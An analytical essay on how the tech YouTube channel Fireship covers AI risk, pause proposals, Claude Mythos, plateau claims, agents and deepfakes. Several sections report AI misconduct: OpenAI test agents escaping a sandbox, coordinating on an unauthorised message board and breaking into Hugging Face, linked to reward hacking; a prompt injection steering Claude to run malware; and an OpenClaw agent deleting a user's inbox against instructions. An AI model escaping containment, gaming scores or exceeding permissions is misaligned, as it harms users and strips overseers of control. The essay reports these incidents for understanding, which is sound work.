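# Fireship on AI risk, "doomers" and AI safety

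## What Fireship is and how to read its jokes as opinions

Fireship is a YouTube channel of programming tutorials and technology news for software developers. Jeff Delaney, a self-taught web developer, founded it in 2017. Electrify Video Partners, a media company that invested in the channel in 2024, says it has 4.3 million subscribers and 760 million lifetime views.

In *Become a sponsor to Jeff Delaney*, Delaney describes himself as an independent app consultant who works with Firebase (Google's toolkit for running apps), Flutter and JavaScript. The blurb of an interview film, which survives in Wizdeo's *Meet Jeff Delaney* (2023), adds that he first wanted to be a pilot and then an accountant, and credits him with an "enigmatic voice" and "dry humour". His early videos had a narrow focus, and descriptions from 2018, reproduced by the social media tracker LunarCrush, send viewers to a site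 called AngularFirebase. The short explainers labelled "100 Seconds of Code" and the news videos came later.

Fireship's news series is called The Code Report, a label that appears in video descriptions from at least March 2022. A typical episode runs for a few minutes and covers one or two events from the week. A deadpan, off-camera narrator talks over a fast run of memes and borrowed clips, and the video usually includes a sponsor message. Of thirty Fireship videos from January to July 2025 listed on thereflex.nl, about half concern AI models, AI companies or AI coding tools.

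### Who owns it and who writes it

Delaney no longer runs Fireship alone, as Electrify Video Partners has invested in the channel. According to its *We scale creator businesses*, Electrify generally buys a majority stake in a channel, keeps the founder as creative lead, and takes over hiring and sponsorship sales. It therefore probably owns a majority of Fireship, but this is unconfirmed because its portfolio page gives the year of the investment and not the size of the stake. Funding from Capital D, a private equity fund, lets Electrify spend up to $85 million on channels and similar businesses.

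Who writes the scripts matters more here than who owns the shares. In July 2024 Electrify advertised for a *Freelance Scriptwriter/Researcher* to write Fireship videos that a narrator could read aloud as written. Another Electrify advert, for a news editor, asked for someone to write scripts alongside "the creator", report to Electrify's head of publishing, and copy the channel's "unique, quirky, and humorous tone". The adverts show that Electrify was looking for writers, but not who wrote any given episode. Delaney also had help before the deal. A team member's portfolio page, titled *Fireship*, lists content creation, video editing and the vetting of sponsors since 2022. A joke in a recent episode may therefore come from a hired writer imitating Delaney, so it is safest to take "Fireship says" as a statement about the narration, not about what Delaney privately believes.

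### Three questions that jokes run together

In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours defines an existential risk as a risk of "permanent loss of civilisation's future potential", either because everyone dies or because the world gets stuck in a much worse state. With AI, the worry is that advanced systems could cause human extinction or permanently take control away from people.

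A doomer is someone who thinks a catastrophe of that kind is likely. The word is usually an insult. AI safety research is work to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent serious harm from them. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on two central parts of it, alignment and control. Alignment means giving a system aims that fit human ones, and control means keeping a system in check even if its aims do not fit. A safety researcher need not be a doomer, since even an improbable disaster can be worth a lot of effort to avoid.

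People who argue about AI risk are often arguing about different things:

- whether AI could cause a catastrophe;
- whether AI does harm now, through fraud, say, or fake images;
- whether companies exaggerate what their AI can do.

Answering one of these questions doesn't commit anyone to an answer on the others. A person can consistently think that a company's benchmark scores are inflated, that its chatbot already does damage, and that a successor ten years on could be lethal. Someone else can accept the scores and still find the talk of extinction silly, without contradiction.

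Fireship's jokes about AI hype are easy to mistake for jokes about AI risk. In July 2025 Fireship covered Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, in a video whose title says it "pushes humanity closer to AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) In the description, Fireship jokes that Musk has the "trust me bro" benchmarks to prove Grok's superiority, then recalls an ugly recent episode by wondering whether the model is still calling itself MechaHitler. The benchmark joke mocks Musk's marketing and has no bearing on what a more capable model might do, though a viewer could easily conclude that Fireship finds the dangers of AI laughable. People can also doubt that AI will keep improving and still take its risks seriously. 80,000 Hours, which ranks AI risk above every other problem, concedes in *Updates to our list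 of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) that AI development might plateau.

### How much a remark is worth

When the narrator makes a claim seriously and in the channel's own voice, that is evidence of Fireship's view, because the channel has committed itself to something that could turn out false. Jokes, titles and descriptions are weaker evidence. A sponsor's message is evidence only of a commercial deal.

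Titles rank low because Fireship exaggerates in them on every subject. According to its titles, Google's image editor "just killed Photoshop", OpenAI made "your entire tech stack obsolete", and CSS, the language that styles web pages, "just changed forever". Microsoft "goes nuclear" in a video about rewriting a compiler. Viewers are unlikely to take these titles as forecasts, so "apocalypse" or "dystopia" in a title about AI is weak evidence that Fireship expects one.

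One video has two titles. LunarCrush lists a tutorial of 31 March 2025 as "Claude's Model Context Protocol is here", a fair summary of a lesson on connecting Anthropic's model Claude to outside data and tools. On thereflex.nl, the same video, with the same YouTube identifier, is titled "I Gave Claude Root Access To My Server". Root access is unlimited control of a machine, so this title sounds like a reckless experiment with a dangerous agent. Anyone collecting titles as evidence of alarm would count this video or leave it out depending on which page they used.

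Descriptions are a little better, because they sometimes contain a plain statement. In one from October 2025, Fireship concedes that "AI coding may be overhyped" before recommending tools that make it work better. The remark has no punchline, so readers can reasonably take it as a mild opinion about hype. But it is still promotional copy, and the video's narration could qualify it or leave it out.

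Jokes can still be evidence of opinion. A single joke about doomers shows very little, but if the same people looked foolish in episode after episode and their opponents never did, the pattern would be hard to explain without some underlying attitude. It also matters who the joke makes fun of, which is sometimes the person giving the warning and sometimes the company that ignored one.

### The robot apocalypse, in a onesie

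"The humanoid-robot dystopia arrived early" (29 October 2025) is a good case to practise on. It covers Neo, a $20,000 household robot from 1X. The description introduces a machine "wrapped in a onesie" that can fold laundry and tidy up after its owner's hangover. It then says that 1X and its many rivals all have plenty of venture capital to spend, and that "they won't stop until they've ushered in the robot apocalypse".

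The description uses the language of a warning, but it doesn't explain how a laundry robot would lead to mass death, estimate the chance, or suggest that anyone do anything about it. The joke depends on the contrast between the onesie and the apocalypse, and the real robot was also far from being able to cause one. The NESS (2025), in a post of 10 November, advised readers to ask of any robot demonstration whether the machine was acting on its own, following a program or being steered by a person. 1X says that Neo works on its own by default and that customers can book a remote human operator for chores it does not know, but early reports suggested that those included nearly every household chore.

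The description also doesn't imply that dangerous robots are impossible or that people who fear them are fools. If anyone looks bad, it is the companies and their investors, who would press on regardless. A convinced doomer could have written the line, and so could someone who thinks the whole subject is a racket. "Dystopia" may not even refer to killer robots. It could refer to a stranger steering a machine around the kitchen, which is unpleasant enough and would make the line a complaint about the present. The description fits each of these readings, so it is poor evidence for any of them.

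### The 80,000 Hours link

On 3 January 2025 Fireship published "The amazing but unsettling future of technology", a survey of trends for programmers. Its description opens by inviting viewers to get the free career guide of 80,000 Hours through a web address made for the channel. Other Fireship descriptions list their sponsors in the same place.

The 80,000 Hours promotion was very probably a paid placement. In *Open position* (2026), 80,000 Hours reports spending around $2 million a year on digital ads, YouTube sponsorships and other marketing since 2022. Its advert for a head of marketing names Veritasium, Kurzgesagt and Wendover Productions among the channels it has sponsored. In a forum post, the organisation calls sponsored placements its biggest single source of growth, with one deal bringing in around 18,000 subscribers. A custom link in the sponsor's slot fits that practice. None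 of this proves payment, and neither the price nor the terms are public.

The sponsorship shows that 80,000 Hours, which has ranked AI risk first since 2016, thought Fireship's viewers worth reaching, and that the channel was willing to carry its message. This doesn't mean Delaney agrees with 80,000 Hours about AI. The ad offered a career guide rather than a warning about extinction, and 80,000 Hours announced its shift of focus towards AGI only three months later, in April 2025. Electrify's commercial team also handles sponsorships from briefing to approval, so Delaney may have had little to do with the choice. At most, the deal is slight evidence that Fireship doesn't refuse to associate with people who worry about AI risk.

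### Sponsors that sell AI coding tools

One link from 80,000 Hours doesn't prove that Fireship sympathizes with AI safety. Companies that sell AI tools to programmers appear repeatedly in the descriptions that LunarCrush reproduces, and by the same reasoning this much longer list of sponsors would prove the opposite.

| Date | Subject of the video | Sponsor's product |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Bun, a JavaScript runtime | DevGPT, code generation |
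| April 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 models | Augment, coding assistant |
| September 2025 | A Linux system for developers | CodeRabbit, code review |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's Sora 2 video model | Blitzy, code generation for companies |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's developer conference | JetBrains Junie, coding agent |
| October 2025 | A cloud outage at Amazon | Traycer, management of coding agents |

Other sponsors, such as the course provider Brilliant and the web host Hostinger, have no such direct stake in what programmers think of AI.

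This money could shape coverage without anyone issuing an instruction. A company selling a coding agent wants viewers who believe that coding agents work. It gains little from an episode arguing that they are useless, and perhaps less from one arguing that the industry should stop, and a writer can avoid those topics without being told to. Repeat business adds to the incentive. Electrify promises integrations that "feel native" in its pitch to brands, and reports there that repeat partners accounted for more than 75% of its sponsored segments in 2025. The tension is common among YouTubers. *Playing Googles Game*, an interview study of twelve educational YouTubers, found people who wanted to share free material widely and also needed to make a living from it.

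The descriptions give some reason to doubt that it has happened at Fireship. In the Sora 2 video, sponsored by Blitzy, Fireship calls OpenAI's product a "slop machine". In the Llama 4 video, sponsored by Augment, Fireship asks whether Meta cheated. CodeRabbit promises in its own message to catch "all your AI slop code". These sponsors evidently put up with rudeness about AI. But the rudeness is aimed at other companies, or at a problem the sponsor offers to fix, so it doesn't hurt the sponsor. A harsh review of Junie in a video sponsored by Junie would be much better evidence of independence.

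Fireship's video descriptions have at times addressed sponsors' influence directly. One from 2021 says that Delaney worked with the team behind the database MongoDB but had "full creative control", and several others from 2021 to 2023 say the video is not sponsored. Those notes predate Electrify's investment. A fairer check would compare sponsored and unsponsored episodes on the same subject. "Claude has taken control of my computer", from October 2024, lists no sponsor in its description. A June 2025 video on Google's command-line AI tool was sponsored by the video service Mux and jokes about handing "total control of your machine over to AI". The joke is much the same in both, though one pair of videos is a small sample and Mux was not selling a coding agent.

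## Extinction warnings, the pause letter and safety researchers

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The signatories did not want to stop AI research in general. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the key companies, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that labs followed them.

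The signatories argued that labs were racing to build "digital minds" that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They warned that machines might flood the public with propaganda, take over people's jobs, eventually outnumber and replace humans, or leave civilisation out of human control. Propaganda and lost jobs don't require superhuman AI, so someone could sign the letter and still find extinction far-fetched. The signatories also quoted OpenAI's statement that it might "at some point" become important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied that this point had already come.

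More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Kahn (2023) reported on it in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. They included Musk, Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and the eminent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter did not explain what a model slightly stronger than GPT-4 would do that GPT-4 could not, or why the pause should last six months.

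### Fireship on pausing AI

Fireship had released a video about the letter by 3 April 2023. The channel later linked to it with a label saying that Elon Musk wanted GPT-5 stopped. That label omits the other signatories and describes a limit on every lab as a ban on one company's next product. But journalists also led with Musk, as in Perrigo (2023), *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*. A link label is also too short to contain an argument, so this one is very weak evidence that Fireship dismissed the letter.

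Putting Musk at the centre invites the objection that a six-month pause would have suited him, like anyone else trying to catch up. He had co-founded OpenAI and left it, and within weeks of the letter, news broke that he was starting his own AI company. Musk admitted in June that he had never expected anyone to comply, as Mollman reported in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (2023).

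None of this refutes the letter, because Musk could have wanted to catch up and still been right about the danger. Bengio and Russell, who are professors, also signed it. Even so, self-interest is a fair reason to trust someone less, since most viewers can't judge whether a future model will be controllable and have to go by who is giving the warning. But by the same reasoning, they should give more weight to Bengio and Russell, which they can't do if they only hear about Musk.

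Fireship made a much fuller case against pausing in "Anthropic is starting to panic…". The video mentions AI solving an 80-year-old geometry problem, which happened in May 2026, so it dates from that month or later. According to BibiGPT's *Anthropic is starting to panic…*, a machine-written summary, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Anthropic has become the most valuable AI company and is planning to sell shares to the public.
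2. It has proposed a pause, on the grounds that AI may soon improve itself without human help and threaten human survival.
3. A pause only works if the whole industry stops at once, and competition makes that unrealistic.
4. Whoever is ahead gains the most from a pause.
5. OpenAI gave similar warnings before it released GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019.
6. So the proposal may be marketing, or an attempt to lock in a lead.

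A machine summary is decent evidence of which arguments a video contains, but poor evidence of how seriously the narrator makes them. The arguments are common, though, and worth testing.

The point about competition is true, and the 2023 signatories agreed with it, which is why they wanted all the key companies included and governments ready to step in. If coordination is hard, a pause is less likely, but the danger is no smaller.

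Whether the leader gains most depends on the rules. Under the 2023 proposal, labs behind GPT-4 could have kept training until they reached its level, while OpenAI stood still. That would have shrunk OpenAI's lead, whereas a freeze on all training would have preserved it. The suspicion can also be adapted to fit a company that is behind or one that is ahead. In 2023 people could say that Musk wanted a pause to catch up, and in 2026 that Anthropic wanted one to stay ahead. If both explanations count as evidence of bad faith, no AI company's call for a pause could count as sincere.

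Anthropic's rivals have also supported slowing down. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* covers an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that called for a slowdown and won support from Musk and from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They would have little reason to back a plan that only protected Anthropic's lead. But people risk nothing by supporting a plan they expect to fail, and Musk had already signed one letter that he expected to fail.

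The GPT-2 comparison has some merit. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared misuse, then released it later in 2019, and no disaster followed. People who have raised one false alarm deserve a little less trust the next time. But GPT-2 struggled to write even a few coherent paragraphs, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about systems that can do scientific research. Current models are starting to do such research, according to BibiGPT's summary of the same video.

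The narrator then reportedly moves from film-style scenarios of enslavement and extinction to an MIT report finding that 95% of company AI projects had produced no meaningful return. That figure is good evidence against hype about profits but weak evidence against a warning about loss of control, because software that loses money can still do damage. It also leads conveniently into a message from the sponsor, Pioneer, which helps companies send work to cheaper models.

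### Superintelligence and the people who worry about it

In June 2024 Fireship made a video about Safe Superintelligence, a company that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had just founded with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly everything. The founders called safe superintelligence "our mission, our name, and our entire product road map" (Fortune, 2024). Fortune also reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and others regard superintelligence as an existential danger.

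Sutskever's company is hard to reconcile with the view that AI warnings are sales talk. According to the newsletter Transformer, Sutskever told Bloomberg that its first product would be safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. It therefore has nothing to sell in the meantime, although a frightening story might still attract investors. Sutskever had also given up a powerful job. Crowley (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever reveals his next move*, says that he and a colleague, Jan Leike, left OpenAI after a dispute about putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Leike then joined Anthropic, a competitor, so the departures don't prove that either man was disinterested. They are still better evidence of sincerity than a signature on a letter, because resigning means giving something up.

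Fireship's choice of subject shows that it considered a safety company newsworthy, but not whether it took Sutskever's fears seriously. Its video descriptions give a little more evidence of whom it usually discusses. In the dozens that LunarCrush reproduces, Musk and Altman appear by name and no safety researcher does. The jokes are also about the executives. The descriptions are short and mostly promotional, so researchers may well come up in the narration, but this is not the pattern one would expect from a channel with a grudge against doomers.

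Fireship tends to treat superintelligence as a promised product. In October 2025 it covered Alibaba's $52 billion "roadmap towards artificial super intelligence". In the description, Fireship asks whether the Chinese company's announcements could really lead to superintelligence, but not whether building it would be a good idea.

The Grok 4 video comes closer to the subject of AI safety. Its description jokes about MechaHitler, the name Musk's chatbot gave itself while praising Hitler on X a few days before the video. This was a small, public failure of alignment in a product that its maker was advertising as the most powerful in the world. The description uses both the failure and the advertising claim to joke about Musk, while a safety researcher would connect them and ask what happens when a much more capable system goes wrong in a less obvious way.

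### Was Mythos too dangerous to release?

Fireship came closest to a verdict on extinction in a video of 10 April 2026, listed in traeai's *Claude Mythos is too dangerous for public consumption* (2026). Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic instead gave selected large companies access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could repair important software first.

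According to daily.dev's page of the same title, the narrator concludes that Mythos is probably a real improvement on earlier models but almost certainly not an existential threat. BibiGPT's summary of the Mythos video gives the same verdict, so it is fairly safe to attribute that verdict to Fireship. The summary also includes a harsher remark about money and marketing, which does not appear on daily.dev's page and may be the summariser's own.

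*Claude Mythos is too dangerous for public consumption*, an unsigned study guide to the video, explains the reasoning in more detail. According to the guide, AI companies follow a familiar pattern. They frighten people about a new model, present themselves as its responsible guardians, and offer restricted access, often to paying corporate customers. The model then proves impressive but well short of apocalyptic.

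The video also objects that Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, only after about 1,000 parallel runs costing nearly $20,000, and that other models might have found it with the same budget. The second point is a fair objection to the idea that Anthropic has something unique. But if it is correct, the danger is more widespread than Anthropic suggested, because people outside Project Glasswing already have those other models. And $20,000 is not a lot of money for a way to crash any OpenBSD machine that an attacker can reach over the internet.

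The objection about Firefox is better. Anthropic reported that Mythos could exploit flaws in the browser 84% of the time. But it tested only Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it switched off the sandbox, which keeps a program away from the rest of the computer. The 84% figure therefore doesn't show how often Mythos could break into the browser people actually use.

Fireship also asks why a model too dangerous for ordinary users should be safe with banks and trillion-dollar corporations. That is a reasonable complaint about power, but it only matters if Mythos can do something important, so it fits poorly with the suggestion that the danger is mostly marketing.

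Fireship was probably right about Mythos as far as extinction is concerned. But the warnings described in the study guide were about national security, the economy and public safety, and a model that is nowhere near able to end the world can still be dangerous in the hands of criminals. Fireship was also judging only one model, in April 2026, while people who fear extinction mostly worry about later ones.

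### The plateau claim

Fireship has had a more substantial reason for doubt than anyone's motives, namely the claim that large language models have plateaued, or stopped improving in ways that matter. If that were true, today's models would be nearly as dangerous as they will ever get, and a catastrophe would have to wait for some other technology.

In *GPT-5 is here... Can it win back programmers?* (8 August 2025), Fireship raises the claim only as a question. In the video's description, it notes OpenAI's boast of "PhD-level" intelligence, objects that "the benchmarks aren't adding up", and asks whether GPT-5 is a major step towards AGI or "just another incremental upgrade". A week after the launch, the panel on IBM's podcast episode *Perplexity’s bid for Chrome, Grok Imagine and GPT-5 check-in* also discussed whether AI development was levelling off. Fireship had not concluded that progress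 was over. Two days before the GPT-5 video, it had described Google's Genie 3, which generates virtual worlds, as "potentially laying the groundwork for AGI".

By 14 January 2026 Fireship seems to have gone further. According to Wordspike's *The unhinged world of tech in 2026* (2026), a machine summary of Fireship's video of that name, large language models have plateaued without reaching true intelligence. The summary cites the disappointing launch of GPT-5 as evidence and predicts that hype will keep the money flowing for several more years. The wording is Wordspike's, so Fireship may have put the point less bluntly. Wordspike also includes what it presents as a direct quotation, in which the narrator calls current AI amazing and reminds viewers that the trend is only a few years old.

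Later results counted against the claim. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which players explore unfamiliar interactive environments to work out how to solve them. When it launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve every environment and that leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

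A single test can mislead, because companies can train their models for it. This is less of a problem for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by merging many benchmarks into one scale. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, five points above the previous best, as Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. In September, Epoch AI had found that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The top score was therefore already rising when Fireship announced the plateau, and GPT-5 was a poor guide to the trend.

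A defender of Fireship could reply that benchmarks are not useful work, and that the failed company projects in the Anthropic video are a better measure. That would support the narrower claim that businesses struggle to make money from AI, but not the claim that the models themselves had stalled. Fireship seems to have dropped the claim about stalled models anyway. Three months after the January video, it called Mythos a real improvement, and in the Anthropic video it reportedly described models that might overtake people at research and coding.

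This removes one reason to dismiss extinction warnings, so anyone who relied on the plateau now needs a different objection. But it doesn't show that the warnings are right. The argument for extinction also requires that very capable systems pursue aims that conflict with human ones, that people fail to notice or stop them, and that the result be fatal or permanent rather than merely expensive. Someone can accept every benchmark score and still reject any of these steps.

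### The break-in at Hugging Face

Some evidence emerged in July 2026 about one of those other steps, whether AI systems will act against their makers' wishes. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by AI agents into the company, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models. Its staff had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and at first they did not know which model was responsible. The following week OpenAI said the model was its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Models that OpenAI was testing had escaped their sandbox and broken into part of Hugging Face's live systems.

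The agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, although nobody had told them to. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, later concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

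Experts disagreed about how to describe the incident. The cybersecurity specialist Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had not really run amok, and the magazine itself described a system that pursued its goal much too far. In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, said it was the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model used for hacking.

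Safety researchers' argument has never depended on AI being malicious. They worry about a system that pursues a high score and ignores any rules that get in the way. Fortune (2026) connects the break-in to reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it as intended. In METR's earlier tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently measure its abilities.

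The break-in was still far from an extinction event. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with help from its own AI tools and worked out what the agents had done. The agents were only trying to better understand the test they were taking. But the incident showed that a leading company could lose control of its models during a test meant to measure how dangerous they were.

It is unclear whether Fireship covered the break-in. Its tone had already changed somewhat by then. In October 2024 it titled a video "Claude has taken control of my computer" when Claude was doing what the user had asked. Its 2026 videos took the models' abilities more seriously but were just as suspicious of the companies. That suspicion would be harder to apply to the break-in. An AI company might exaggerate the danger of its own model to impress customers, but the victim announced this attack, before anyone knew whose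 model was to blame. Fireship's best objection to the Mythos figures, that Anthropic had switched off the sandbox, would not apply either, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a sandbox.

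## Misuse, deepfakes and jobs

Hackers, fake images and unemployment may worry even people who find extinction far-fetched, since these harms are already visible. Fireship covers all three. It explains software flaws with some care, mostly jokes about deepfakes, and tells programmers that AI is not about to take their jobs.

### Running a model without safeguards

"This new AI is powerful and uncensored… Let's run it" (18 December 2023) is about Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, a model that anyone can download. Other developers had retrained Mixtral to stop refusing requests, which is what "uncensored" means here. In the description, which LunarCrush reproduces, Fireship promises to show viewers how to run these versions and train them on their own data. The description mentions no danger, and "uncensored" is a selling point.

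Critics had already warned of the danger. 404 Media covered an earlier Mistral model in *260 Million AI Company Releases Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions on Murder*, and noted that the company disclosed the model's lack of moderation only after releasing it. Supporters of "effective accelerationism", who think rapid AI development is the only way to save humanity, praised the release.

Fireship's description links to an essay by Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored models. Hartford asked GPT-4 to rebut the essay, and a repost of the exchange includes GPT-4's summary of the case against safeguards, which is that they can block creative and legitimate work, narrow the range of views and take control away from users. In *dolphin-mixtral-8x7b*, Hartford asks users not to put the model in charge of any robot factories and tells them that they are the "sole author" of anything they generate.

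Hartford has a good case when a model refuses to help with a crime novel, but a much weaker one when someone else gets hurt, because holding the fraudster solely responsible doesn't help a fraud victim. A company can also cut off a customer who abuses its online chatbot, but nobody can cut off a person running a model at home.

Fireship's tutorial probably added little to this risk, because the models were already public and most viewers presumably wanted a free or private alternative to GPT-4. But the video suggests Fireship cared more about users' freedom than about misuse. Fireship showed the same preference later when it complained that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to large companies.

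### Agents with the keys to the computer

"Claude has taken control of my computer..." (23 October 2024) covered a feature that let Claude operate a computer much as a person would. The title is alarming, but the description contains nothing about what could go wrong.

Two days later, *ZombAIs* (Willison, 2024) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had put an instruction on a web page telling Claude to download a program and open it. Claude did so, and the program let an attacker control the machine. In this type of attack, called prompt injection, an AI agent treats text written by a stranger as an order from its user. Rehberger's attack came too late for Fireship to report, but prompt injection was already familiar, and Willison thought the attack should surprise nobody who had been paying attention. Fireship's title also suggested the wrong culprit, because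 a stranger was using Claude to take control.

The video "The wild rise of OpenClaw...", from 30 January 2026, is much better evidence of how Fireship handled this kind of risk. OpenClaw is a free assistant that uses models such as Claude to act on its owner's behalf. It can install software, make calls and run much of a person's digital life, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. Sozai's *The wild rise of OpenClaw…* has a full transcript of the video, so readers can see the jokes in context.

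The narrator calls OpenClaw "dangerous" early on. When the installer prompts him to read a document about security risks, he replies "I like to live dangerously" and moves on. His only security advice to viewers is to keep one access token safe, like a password. He ends by calling OpenClaw an amazing tool that viewers will definitely want to try.

Programmers will get the joke and at least learn from it that a security document exists. But people copy tutorials step by step, so skipping a safety step matters more here than in a news report. A viewer would learn that OpenClaw is risky, but not what the risk is or how to reduce it.

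The sponsorship made a fuller warning less attractive. Video Highlight's *The wild rise of OpenClaw* reproduces a description offering a discount on Hostinger servers with one-click installation of OpenClaw. Renting a separate server is a sensible precaution because it keeps the agent away from the files on its owner's computer, but the narrator recommends self-hosting as a way to avoid paying a startup $29 a month. A separate server also doesn't protect an email account that the owner has connected to the agent.

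The risks soon led to real incidents. In February Willison (2026) quoted a user who had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it delete her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. In March Krebs on Security (2026) described an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, that began with a prompt injection. The attack installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

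Fireship returned to OpenClaw on 23 April with *I finally found a use case for OpenClaw…* (2026). In the video's description, the channel concedes that the tool's rise had set off "a record number of security advisories". It lists fixing OpenClaw's security issues among the topics, and says that a talk by the tool's creator, Peter Steinberger, persuaded it to try again. This is a change from January, when the narrator skipped the security issues. But Hostinger again sponsored the video to sell OpenClaw hosting, and more than a thousand people liked a comment calling it "an entire ad for Hostinger".

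### Software flaws and Claude Mythos

Fireship is more careful with flaws in ordinary software. In December 2025, when researchers found a critical vulnerability in React, a toolkit for building web pages, Fireship promised to show viewers how the attack worked. It had earlier published a technical breakdown of a similar flaw in Next.js, a related tool. Many viewers use this software at work and might have to fix it themselves.

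According to the study guide to Fireship's Mythos video of April 2026, the video also described, in similar technical detail, several of the flaws that Anthropic said its model had found. One was a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, which a malicious video file could exploit to corrupt a computer's memory. Others let a web page break out of the browser or gave an attacker full control of a Linux machine. The video also mentioned that the US Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve had called emergency meetings with bank chiefs. Fireship doubted whether Mythos was as exceptional as Anthropic claimed.

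Fireship suggested that other models might have found the same bugs as Mythos on the same budget. The security expert Bruce Schneier similarly argued, in The Tech Report's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* (2026), that many smaller models were just as capable. *Dissecting Mythos, The $0 Security Stack, GitHub Action Red Team Framework*, an issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec, covered efforts to reproduce the Mythos discoveries with public models. That work supports Fireship's suggestion.

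An attacker who finds a flaw still has to turn it into a working attack, and here the gap between models was much larger. According to *How scary is Claude Mythos*, Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned Firefox bugs into working attacks 1% of the time, compared with 72% for Mythos. If both models benefited from the switched-off defences that Fireship objected to, that benefit doesn't explain the difference between them, and neither does a bigger computing budget for bug-hunting.

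Anthropic called Mythos a "watershed moment for security" and said it had found thousands of serious flaws. It described only a few of them because over 99% were still unpatched, so outsiders had to take a lot on trust. If the figure is right, AI can find flaws faster than people repair them, and that danger doesn't depend on Mythos being unique.

### Deepfakes and slop

A deepfake can do harm by deceiving people, as when a fraudster imitates a relative's voice, or by humiliating someone, even if everyone knows it is fake. An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, began to apply in December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. A separate complaint is about "slop", meaning cheap, low-quality AI content that crowds out better work. Better technology may make slop more watchable and deepfakes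 more dangerous.

Fireship came closest to a serious warning about deepfakes in "Wake up babe, a dangerous new open-source AI model is here", a video from 19 August 2024 about Flux, Black Forest Labs' image generator. Four days earlier, Goldman (2024) had reported that Musk's Grok chatbot was using Flux to make images with few guardrails. A machine summary, *Wake up babe, a dangerous new open-source AI model is here* (2024), indicates that Fireship cited Google DeepMind research naming impersonation as a major form of AI abuse, then connected this to Flux's ability to impersonate people.

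The video then reportedly showed viewers how to run Flux at home, train it on their own pictures and turn the results into video. These techniques have innocent uses, such as making pictures of oneself or a product, but they also make it easier to imitate someone without their consent. Fireship apparently treated the danger as proof that the model was good. The summary also mentions a segment on building an "AI partner", a running joke on the channel.

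That joke supplied the title of "Our AI girlfriends just leveled up big time" (10 March 2025), a video on Sesame, a company whose AI voices sound unusually human. The video promises to explain how conversational speech models work. Its description doesn't mention scams, although a convincing voice is useful to phone scammers. Fireship later seems to have used an AI voice itself. Viewers of its April 2026 OpenClaw video discussed an AI-generated clip of the narrator's voice, and one joked that he had made the clip worse on purpose so that the rest would sound real.

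On 1 October 2025 Fireship covered Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, in "OpenAI's new slop machine is open for business". In the description, Fireship calls Sora 2 more realistic and controllable than anything before it, then asks whether content creators are "about to go the way of the dodo". The title is a complaint about quality and the question is about work, but neither is about deception, even though the realism Fireship praises is what would make a fake news clip convincing. Similarly, in an August 2025 description, Fireship says a Google image editor can make any alteration to a photo while keeping a character consistent, and asks only how good it is in practice.

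Of these four videos, only the Flux one seems to have treated impersonation as a problem. Fireship complains instead about AI flooding YouTube with slop, perhaps because that would affect its own channel.

### Will programmers keep their jobs?

Fireship was joking about AI and programming jobs by 9 May 2023, when it published "A Day in the Life of a Proompt Engineer", described as a glimpse of a future software developer who relies on AI. A month earlier, it had released a straightforward tutorial on programming with ChatGPT and GPT-4, teaching a version of the job it later mocked. Because the May video is a sketch, it is poor evidence of what Fireship expected to happen to programming jobs.

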